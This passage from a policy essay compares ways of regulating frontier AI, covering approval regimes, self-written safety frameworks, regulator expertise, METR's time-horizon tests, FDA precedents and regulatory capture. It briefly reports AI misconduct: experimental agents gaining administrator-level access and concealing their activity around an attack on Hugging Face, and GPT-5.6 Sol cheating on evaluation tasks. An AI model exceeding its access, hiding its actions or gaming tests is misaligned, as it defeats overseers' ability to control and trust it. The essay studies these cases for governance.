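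Approval also makes one kind of breach much easier to prove. An enforcer may need months of internal records to show that a company broke its own safety framework, but only the advertisement and the list of certificates to show that it sold a model without a certificate. For uncertified sales, d and q are both close to 1, so a fine only slightly larger than the gain is enough to deter them.

The drawback of requiring approval for every release is that the regulator's own failings would affect everyone. In the spring of 2026 the European Commission's AI Office had 140 staff, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Fortune (2026) reported that it was adding 38 more that summer. Even if all the new staff worked on safety, fewer than 80 people would cover the more than 30 companies to which the Commission sent questions in August. Under the EU's present law, a shortage of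 staff means fewer checks. Under an approval requirement, the same shortage would delay products across the continent, and companies would press the office either to hire or to approve faster.

A legislature can limit the wait for approval by setting a deadline, but it has to decide what happens when the regulator misses it. Under the FDA's original 60-day limit, a company could sell a new drug if the agency hadn't acted in time, which lost much of the benefit of requiring approval. A better compromise might let the regulator extend the deadline once if it publishes its reasons. This would still protect the public when an application turned out to be complicated, and a company would know the longest it could have to wait.

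### A promise the company wrote itself

Rules are hardest to enforce when the company wrote them. SB 53 lets a developer weaken its own framework, so a company that plans ahead never has to break it. A company can also leave the text unchanged and dispute what it means.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework led to an argument of this kind in February 2026, when the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI for the first time treated a new model as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The framework calls for special safeguards to prevent models with high cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards and so had broken SB 53 (Fortune, 2026).

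OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards are necessary only when a model has both high cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work unaided for long periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. The attorney general does not appear to have made any public finding.

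The dispute is awkward for SB 53 whichever reading is right. OpenAI wrote the ambiguous sentence and, on the day it released the model the sentence applied to, explained what it had meant. A court might not accept the explanation, but the law also excuses a company's statements about compliance if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A company with an ambiguous framework will often have a reasonable argument. Courts commonly read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and legislators could tell courts to read safety frameworks the same way, which would give companies a reason to write clearly.

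However, if enforcement is so strict that every cautious classification brings extra legal duties, companies may start waiting for proof before they classify a model as dangerous. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold and was treating it as High anyway. That cautious choice exposed the company to the allegation.

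Ayobami (2025) observes in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that two developers with similar models can reach opposite conclusions about risk because each sets its own thresholds. Meta's framework, for example, depends on whether a model gives "significant uplift" to an attacker or would "uniquely enable" an attack, and people can disagree about both. Ayobami proposes that regulators define each level of risk by listing things a model can do. A model would reach the third of four levels for autonomy if, for instance, it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The law would then specify what a developer must do at each level, instead of letting it promise that it "may pause" if necessary.

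Banks went through a similar change. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they designed the hypothetical recessions they used to test their own finances. After the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Reserve supplied the scenarios, so a bank could no longer pass by choosing a mild recession. Banks could still use their own models to estimate their losses.

Common definitions would make breaches easier to prove and stop a company from quietly changing its thresholds, but would still leave some room for argument. At the third level, Ayobami would allow release only with safeguards that reduce the real-world risk to "a medium level", which is no clearer than the phrases he criticises. The developer would also still run most of the tests, though he wants government-accredited auditors to check the results and the regulator to audit the most dangerous models itself.

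Under approval regulation, the regulator writes the requirements, so the developer can't rewrite them after a bad result. The developer can still ask for an exemption, as Boeing did, but someone else has to grant it.

### Use inside the company

Approval no longer makes breaches easier to detect when a company uses a model only internally, because there is no advertisement to compare with the list of certificates. *Certified Safe* includes secret use by a company's own engineers in the first challenge it identifies for its proposal.

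A developer may have a strong incentive not to comply. Suppose a model helps a company's engineers finish its successor a month sooner, and that this is worth $300 million. If outsiders have a 5% chance of discovering the violation, the fine has to exceed $6 billion to deter the company, even if proof is certain. That is almost three times the European maximum for a company with $70 billion in turnover. A legislature would find it hard to justify fines that high, so it makes more sense to raise the chance of detection.

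*Certified Safe* calls for urgent research on tracking and detecting the use of computing power. Running a large model for thousands of employees takes many chips, and an inspector could compare a data centre's activity with the work the company has declared. But companies train models, test them and run them for customers on much the same equipment, so an inspector might be unable to detect a small team using a forbidden model. An employee who knows about the team's use of the model is likely to be a better source of evidence than data on computing power.

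Procedural rules have the same weakness, because a company that left a risk assessment out of its summaries to California would be hard to catch. The incidents of 2026 suggest that even honest summaries could leave out a lot. California alleges that OpenAI's experimental agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company. A developer that has lost control of its systems can't give an accurate account of how it uses its models.

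Fines achieve little when nobody can detect the breach. Detecting secret internal use of a model probably requires unannounced inspections with access to the logs, whether the law sets procedural rules or leaves decisions to an independent body.

### The record to December 2026

American enforcement has so far relied mainly on general laws. Of the three state frontier laws, only SB 53 had duties that had taken effect. The complaint against OpenAI relies on public nuisance law and California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Its title page does not cite SB 53, although a breach of another statute can count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

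The fraud claim resembles SB 53's duty to follow a published framework. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models under strict control while violating its own internal policies. The nuisance claim goes further, because the court would have to weigh the danger of the testing against its social value, regardless of what the company had promised. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major developer has identified.

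California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. The total could depend far more on how the court counts violations than on the amount per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, or about three minutes of OpenAI's reported revenue. If it instead counted a misleading statement once for each of a million users, the penalty would be $2.5 billion per defendant.

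The state also asks the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Taking away profits doesn't deter much without an added penalty, because a company that is caught half the time and loses only its gains from those breaches still keeps half the total on average. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost the company more than any of the fines, and disobeying it would be contempt of court. The case was only beginning in November, and no court had ruled on the allegations.

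Other states have concentrated on harm to users. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, accusing them of releasing ChatGPT knowing it was harmful, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, PPC Land (2026) reported. Naming Altman personally could matter more than the amount, since he may feel a fine that is trivial for the company. By November at least eight states were suing over ChatGPT's effects on children and adults. These cases may make developers more careful with consumer products, but they have little to do with training or internal use.

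Under the AI Act, the European Commission has had formal powers to investigate and penalise developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, and it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if those don't settle its concerns. Private talks are quick and inexpensive, but the public can't tell whether a company has changed anything as a result.

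The Commission first used these powers in late August, when it sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia about safety, security and how they train their models, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The Commission did not name the recipients, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

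The prospect of formal powers may have strengthened the Commission's position even before those powers took effect. While Anthropic was reluctant to give EU institutions access to Mythos, a Commission spokesman said the Commission would ensure it got access, if necessary, once August came, according to IAPP. By early September, however, the Commission had publicly used the powers only to ask questions.

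The fastest intervention of the year was the June export-control directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which involved neither a safety law nor an alleged breach. Anthropic announced the directive three days after launching both, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). California, which had to investigate before asking a court to act, filed its lawsuit four months after the attack on Hugging Face.

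## Expertise: who knows enough to decide

A regulator that can stop a model within days may still stop the wrong one if it doesn't understand the models it reviews. The main argument for leaving decisions with developers is that they know their own models best, outsiders can't acquire the same knowledge, and nobody can decide well without it. If all three claims are true, giving a decision to an independent body makes the decision worse, however honest the body is.

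### What developers know

Developers start with a large advantage. A company knows what data it used to train a model, can compare copies saved at different points in training, and can read the logs of what the model did in tests. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most of the researchers who could evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power.

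But even the company that knows the most can know too little. The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, and the panel's first thematic brief dealt with the attack on Hugging Face. The panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* reports that no human directed the agents' individual steps.

OpenAI had some of the evidence long before it understood it. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers saw the traffic in May but understood it only in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool also raised an alarm in late June, and that the staff on call looked into it and decided the evaluation could continue.

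People disagree about what went wrong. In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. It was more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery.

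These two explanations call for different experts. If OpenAI neglected ordinary security, a competent outside inspector might have found the problem without knowing how the models work. If the agents were hiding their activity, they could fool even their developers, and outsiders with the same logs might have done no better. Under either explanation, the developer knew more than outsiders but didn't stop in time.

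Developers also lack the classified intelligence that governments have. A company may know how well its model answers questions about a pathogen, but not which groups are trying to obtain the pathogen.

### What outsiders can learn

Governments struggle to hire people with the necessary skills because AI companies pay much more. The main pay scale for US civil servants stopped at $195,200 a year in 2025, and the UK's AI Security Institute advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000. In June 2025, Sam Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million.

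The British institute still built a technical staff of more than 100, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so pay isn't the only thing that attracts researchers. It also started with £100 million of public money, while Congress provided its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with up to $10 million in 2024.

An independent body wouldn't need to outbid developers for thousands of people. Paying a hundred researchers $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, which is less than it cost to train each of the most capable models of 2024, according to *Certified Safe*. Congress would have to lift the pay limits or, as Hassabis proposes, put the body outside the civil service.

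Good staff also need access to the models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and METR both get it through voluntary agreements. For its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), and the raw reasoning the model writes out before it answers. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's account of the results before METR could publish it.

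Anthropic later gave much deeper access to METR, which was trying to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), from 12 August to 29 October 2026 METR could see data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and could interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7 times. METR's was higher because it included newer models that were still secret.

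Outsiders can therefore learn important things about a developer that the public doesn't know, but it takes time. METR spent eleven weeks on essentially one question at one company, while the Senate's proposed safety board would have had 45 days to judge a whole model. A permanent team of evaluators would be faster, since it wouldn't have to learn how the company works each time.

Some inside knowledge is also less informative than one might expect. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

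The public learned much less than METR did. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers move faster. A regulator with a legal right to such evidence could rely on it without publishing it. But the regulator might not find the answer there, because researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to interpret much of what Anthropic redacted.

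A body with little access of its own has to rely largely on the industry's account of itself. The UN panel warned in its first report that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, point out that the panel's own claims about what AI can do rely heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them.

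### Evidence that firms gather only because they must

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA, argues that approval regulation creates knowledge that developers don't already have. A company that can't sell a product until it has convinced a regulator will run experiments that it would otherwise skip. The FDA used its power over approval to shape how drug companies do research, including the now standard sequence of trials, which starts with a few people and moves to larger groups if the results are good.

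Companies may learn little about their products when nobody requires them to, as the drugs on the market in 1962 show. That year, Congress began requiring manufacturers to prove that new drugs were effective, not just safe. The FDA then reviewed the products it had approved since 1938 on safety alone, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 ineffective. The manufacturers could have discovered this themselves but had little reason to look, and doctors had prescribed some of these drugs for decades.

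A frontier developer is in a similar position if the law doesn't require it to test for a particular danger. It may well know more about its model than any regulator does and still know nothing about that danger. A procedural rule can require that test, but then the company only has to carry it out as the law describes. Under approval regulation, the company has to persuade the regulator, so it has a reason to answer questions the law didn't anticipate.

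Carpenter nonetheless doubts that the FDA's methods would transfer easily to AI. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell give several reasons. Unlike a drug, which is a fixed chemical, a model changes whenever someone retrains it or connects it to new tools, so it is hard to say exactly what the regulator has approved. Nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the worst harms. Dangers may also spread from one system to another, and many companies besides the developer may contribute to the final product. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators could learn from other kinds of AI rules first, while researchers improve the tests.

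That is a serious qualification, because a regulator can demand only experiments that somebody knows how to run. Researchers can test a drug by giving it to some patients and not to others and counting how many recover, but they can't run that kind of trial on a catastrophe.

### Two deciders with the same test result

Even a body that knew exactly as much as the developer might make a different decision. Suppose that 5% of new models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones but also wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. For 1,000 models, the results would be:

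| | Models that pass | Models the test flags |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 10 | 40 |
| Safe | 855 | 95 |
| Chance that one of them is dangerous | 10 in 865, or 1.2% | 40 in 135, or 30% |

Whoever decides whether to release a model has to weigh the benefit if it is safe, B, against the loss if it is dangerous, L. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, the expected benefit is (1 − p)B and the expected loss is pL. Release is worthwhile when p is below B/(B + L).

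Suppose B is 1. A company that counts a loss of only 10, because most of the harm would fall on other people, will release a model if the chance of danger is below 1/11, or about 9%. A public body that counts a loss of 1,000 will release it only if the chance is below 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Both would hold back a model that the test flagged. If the model passed, both would know that the chance of danger is 1.2%, so the company would release it and the public body wouldn't.

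More expertise would end this disagreement only if it produced a much better test. If the test caught at least 98.3% of dangerous models instead of 80%, the body would accept a model that passed. Three tests of the present quality would also be enough if their mistakes were unrelated, because only 0.8% of dangerous models would pass all three. But 257 of the 950 safe models would fail at least one test. The mistakes would probably also be related, since a model that hides an ability in one test may hide it in the next.

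The stricter decider isn't always right. If the company releases all 865 models that pass, the public gains 855 from the safe ones and suffers 10 dangerous releases. That is better than releasing nothing if the true loss from each dangerous model is below 85.5. If the loss were 50, the company would have undercounted the harm but still made the better choice, with a net benefit of 355. If it were 1,000, the releases would leave the public 9,145 worse off.

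Even if good decisions need the developer's knowledge, they also need a decider who counts the losses roughly correctly. A developer's expertise gives it no particular advantage in counting losses that fall on other people.

### Experts or elected politicians

Someone has to choose how heavily to count those losses. Alesina and Tabellini also compare politicians and unelected officials on skill. In their basic model the outcome of a policy is

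y = θ + a

where θ is the decision-maker's ability and a is effort. The public sees only the outcome, so it can't distinguish skill from hard work.

In the model, an official wants future employers to think she is able. Every improvement in the outcome helps her reputation equally, so she works until the burden of one more unit of effort equals the benefit to her reputation, which is set at 1. A politician only needs an outcome good enough to win re-election. He works until the burden of one more unit of effort reaches 1/(σ√2π), or about 0.4/σ, where σ measures how much ability varies from person to person and the value of holding office is 1.

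For example, suppose that the burden of effort a is a²/2, so that the next unit adds a. The official always puts in 1 unit. The politician puts in 2 units if ability varies little (σ = 0.2), but only 0.4 if it varies a lot (σ = 1). When success depends mostly on talent, working a little harder hardly changes a politician's chance of re-election, so he puts in less effort. Alesina and Tabellini conclude that politicians are better suited to tasks in which effort matters more than technical ability, and officials to tasks that require a lot of skill.

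Besides skill, commitment and changing aims, they consider who gains and who loses from a policy. Officials do better where small but powerful groups have a lot at stake, while politicians do better where a good policy has to compensate the losers. Monetary policy suits officials because it takes considerable skill and most people agree that it should control inflation. Foreign policy suits politicians because its aims can change overnight, as America's did after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

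Governing frontier AI involves both kinds of decision. Estimating the chance that a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes rare skills, and the aim of preventing such an attack is unlikely to change. Deciding how much risk to accept for faster medical research, or for a lead over China, is a judgement about what the public wants. It would make sense for a legislature to set the acceptable level of risk and for experts to judge whether a model meets it. Alesina and Tabellini's basic model can't be used to predict how well this would work, because it assigns the whole policy to either politicians or officials. It also compares those two groups only with each other, so it doesn't show that either would decide better than a developer.

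### Mistakes at the FDA

The FDA has judged thousands of drugs, so its record is a useful guide to how expert bodies go wrong. The agency can approve a harmful drug or keep a good one from patients.

The FDA's best-known success was not approving thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe, when an American company applied to sell it in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, the agency's reviewer, found the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more. Each time she judged the application incomplete, the agency's 60-day deadline restarted. Late in 1961, doctors abroad reported that the drug caused severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, but *Certified Safe* reports only 17 affected births in the United States.

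Kelsey hadn't known about the birth defects. She knew less about thalidomide than its manufacturers did, but made a better decision because they had to convince her. A decision-maker with limited knowledge can sometimes decide well if the law allows them to find the evidence inadequate.

The agency has also approved drugs that did great harm. It approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and the manufacturer withdrew it five years later after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

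Such disasters are rare, but the agency often learns about lesser dangers after approval. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), Downing and colleagues followed the 222 new treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Significant safety problems later emerged with 71 of them, or 32%. Only three left the market, and most of the others received stronger warnings. A treatment can deserve a warning and still be worth having, so 32% is far above the rate of mistaken approvals and is a better measure of how much even large trials miss.

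Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn's *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, a 30- or 45-day deadline for reviewing AI models could also lead to more safety problems, particularly if the reviewing body has too few staff.

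Mistaken refusals and delays are much harder to count, because patients rarely know that a drug they never received would have saved them. The economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) found that the number of new drugs introduced each year fell by more than half after the 1962 law, and attributed most of the drop to the law. Critics replied that the number had already been falling and that other countries had seen declines too. Officials at an agency may also lean towards refusal because they fear blame for a bad approval.

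In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat compare the harm of approving a drug that doesn't work with the harm of rejecting one that does. Drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5% chance that a drug that doesn't work will appear to work. They calculated which chance would do the least total harm, given how deadly each disease is. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and has few treatments, the best figure was between 23.9% and 27.8%, so the usual standard is far too strict. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the standard is somewhat too lenient.

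An expert agency that applies one standard to decisions with very different stakes can be too strict in some and too lenient in others. An AI regulator would run the same risk if it required equal proof for a model available to everyone and for a version that only a few hospitals could use. The use-specific requirements in *Certified Safe* would avoid this.

### How far tests can support a decision

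The FDA makes these mistakes even though it has evidence from randomised trials on thousands of patients. No evidence about frontier AI is as reliable. METR's best-known measurement, the time horizon, illustrates the difficulty. METR estimates how long a human expert would need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records which ones a model completes. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that would take an expert two hours.

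METR has been frank about the limits of this number. In January one of the main researchers behind it, writing for METR (2026), said that many people overstate its precision. It is also commonly misread as the length of time a model can work alone. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that models were already close to exhausting even an expanded set of tasks. The harder tasks distinguish strong models, so when few of them remain unsolved, small choices in the analysis have large effects. In March METR (2026) described a correction to its statistical method that had lowered recent models' results by up to 20% and changed older models' results less. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable.

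GPT-5.6 Sol caused a more basic problem. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. Its result therefore depended mainly on how METR treated the cheating, as R&D World reported:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 |
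| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. If a law required outside approval for models with a horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under the first method and covered under the other two. All three methods use the same test runs, so a company that picked the method after seeing the results could choose whether the law applied to it.

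METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks by adding much longer and more open-ended ones. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still reported that the abilities useful in AI research were becoming harder to measure. Some of the new tasks call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. People have to assess this kind of work, whereas a computer can check whether a program runs, so these tests are slower and leave more room for disagreement.

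The usual tests may therefore exaggerate what models can do in practice. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they do, because real research is much messier than tasks that a computer can mark. His data cover how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the length of real tasks models could do at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. But a test can also miss an ability, if the testers don't know how to draw it out or the model conceals it. A regulator can't correct for both errors by adding a safety margin in one direction.

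The time horizon also doesn't measure danger. A model that can do a week's programming might be harmless or disastrous, depending on how well the system is protected. To turn a test score into the p of the earlier example, someone has to estimate who would use the model, what they would attempt and which defences would stop them.

These gaps affect licences and audits as well as companies' own decisions. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues examined whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing were technically and institutionally feasible in the United States. A licence needs criteria that the regulator can measure, but researchers haven't agreed on how to measure safety. An audit needs an accepted standard and auditors without conflicts of interest. Guha and colleagues warn against introducing heavy regulation before dealing with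 such problems.

Their warning applies most strongly to a rule that requires proof of safety, because no developer could now supply that proof for a model with dangerous abilities. A regulator that insisted on it might refuse every new model for years. The warning applies less to narrower questions, such as whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing. Testers can show that it can by getting the model to do it, and a regulator can act on that result without a theory of safety. If the testers don't succeed, that is much weaker evidence that the model can't do it.

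An independent body could make these weak tests somewhat more informative without knowing more than the developer. Before a test begins, it could decide how to count cheating. It could also use the secret tests that Hassabis proposes and the repeat experiments in *Certified Safe*. It still could not have determined whether GPT-5.6 Sol's true horizon was 11 hours or 270.

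## Capture: whose interests the rules and the bodies come to serve

Capture happens when regulated companies or another narrow group influence regulation to serve their interests instead of the public's. An evaluator who can't tell whether a model's time horizon is 11 hours or 270 has to use her judgement, and the company has a reason to try to influence it. Legislators who write rules face similar pressure. Supporters and opponents of AI laws both allege capture, so it helps to know what evidence would prove it.

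### From Stigler's claim to a test

In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. The article made the idea of capture famous, although Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

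His argument depends on who bothers to organise. Suppose that each year a rule costs 100 million customers $5 each and earns five companies $100 million each. Few customers would spend an afternoon fighting it, but each company would spend millions to keep it. ProMarket (2021) lists lobbying, campaign money and jobs for departing politicians among the means such a small group can use.

Stigler also thought that researchers should infer a law's purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that this method finds capture almost everywhere, because nearly every regulation makes somebody better off. Under their definition, regulation must move consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest, and the industry must have intended this and acted to bring it about. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore:

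- say what the public interest is, precisely enough for others to be able to show that the account is wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry;
- show that the industry wanted the change and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Intentions are hard to prove, so this test will miss some real cases. Carpenter and Moss accept that because they think false alarms are more common. One supposedly classic case of capture is American radio regulators' refusal in 1927 to expand the broadcast spectrum. Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that a closer look at the history found essentially no evidence of capture. Listeners and manufacturers had supported the decision along with the established broadcasters.

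The hardest part of identifying capture in frontier AI regulation is defining the public interest. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket using statutes as the measure, so that capture means advancing industry's interests instead of the statute's purpose. That test would work for an agency applying an established law, but it can't show whether companies captured the statute itself. Much of the argument about frontier AI is over what the statutes should require.

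Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose an AI law would prevent $10 billion of expected harm a year at a cost of $4 billion. If lobbying weakens it so that it prevents only $7 billion at the same cost, the public still gains $3 billion, and Carpenter and Moss would call the capture weak. If it prevents only $3 billion, the public loses $1 billion and would be better off without the law. They would call this strong capture, which they suspect is rare. A weakly captured law is still worth having and perhaps repairing, though Stigler's followers often treated any capture as a reason to deregulate.

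### Money, information, outlook and politics

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is an early account of how companies influence AI policy. It draws on 17 interviews with policy experts, held in January and February 2024, before any American state had passed a law on frontier AI. The researchers contacted nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models, so the study records outsiders' views. Most interviewees did not believe that US policy already reflected capture, though many worried about how much influence the industry had.

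Industry seldom uses bribes to gain influence in the United States. Moss and Carpenter think unspoken exchanges are much more typical, such as a campaign contribution or the prospect of a good job. Wei and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about how much the movement of staff between government and industry mattered in early 2024, but several expected it to grow once there were rules to interpret. Two of them independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements.

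Companies can also influence a regulator by choosing what information to share with it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators and a few firms hold most of the resources, all of which is true of frontier AI. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. One expert said that voluntary commitments such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy essentially set the agenda for regulation. California later built SB 53 around the safety frameworks that companies had already adopted.

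A regulator that relies on companies for information may favour them without meaning to. Moss and Carpenter describe research by the political scientist Nolan McCarty on industries so complex that even a well-meaning regulator has to learn from the firms it oversees. The resulting rules may suit those firms and still be better for the public than a ban or no rules.

Capture through a shared outlook is harder to detect. Officials may adopt the industry's outlook and sincerely believe that helping the industry serves the public. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture. In seven of the interviews, experts were concerned about the status of AI executives and engineers. One thought that elected officials liked to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Such cases are hard to judge by Carpenter and Moss's test, because an executive can change an official's outlook without planning to.

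Elected politicians may push a regulator towards an industry for reasons of their own. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, many people blamed capture at the Minerals Management Service, the agency that oversaw offshore drilling. Moss and Carpenter cite research that found some industry influence there, but also pressure from voters and legislators, who had given the agency potentially incompatible aims. They also cite research on mine safety, which found that political appointees affected enforcement beyond any effect the industry had.

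Groups other than AI companies might also capture an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists schools and universities, healthcare, finance, lawyers and media companies among the established interests that AI could threaten. For example, a medical association could press a regulator to treat a model that gives good diagnoses as a safety problem. A body with power over every release would be a more attractive target for such groups than an office that receives reports.

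### When each design is exposed

Companies have the best chance to influence a procedural rule while legislators are writing or amending it. CSIS found that an early version of New York's RAISE Act required outside evaluation of models, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and took it out before the final vote. New York's legislators also dropped whistleblower protections, and California's dropped a proposal to have the attorney general report to them on dangerous developers too small for the law to cover.

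Companies have fewer opportunities for influence after a law has passed, but some remain. An attorney general can decide not to sue, and an office with rulemaking authority, like New York's, can write lenient rules. A developer can also weaken its own safety framework without persuading anyone.

A standing body is exposed to capture whenever it makes a decision and whenever someone appoints its members. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the commission that regulated railroads. He predicted that the older the commission got, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what an interested observer expected.

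If ten models a year need approval, a body makes 50 decisions in five years. A company gains more from an exemption in a statute, which benefits it in all 50, than from swaying a single decision. But a company could also benefit repeatedly if a sympathetic chair is appointed, since she could influence every decision during her term. Because any future president could probably dismiss a federal body's members, a company might need to persuade only the White House.

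However, a captured appointment may be easier to correct than a captured law. A new chair can apply a stricter test to the next model, but to restore outside evaluation to SB 53, California's legislature would have to pass another bill over the same opposition.

### Who should choose and pay the checker

The strongest evidence on protecting a checker comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants with high pollution potential had to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' emissions three times a year and reported to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement. The researchers worked with the regulator and randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new arrangement.

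| | Usual arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid, and how much | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Very little oversight | A separate team measured again for a random 20% of readings |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 6% |

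A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors who charged the usual price had evidently not taken all the measurements. Suspiciously many readings fell just below the legal limit under the old arrangement. In the second year, the researchers also paid the more accurate auditors more, without raising the average fee.

The plants under the new arrangement also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for large violations. Some auditing firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement in reporting didn't come simply from replacing dishonest firms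 with honest ones.

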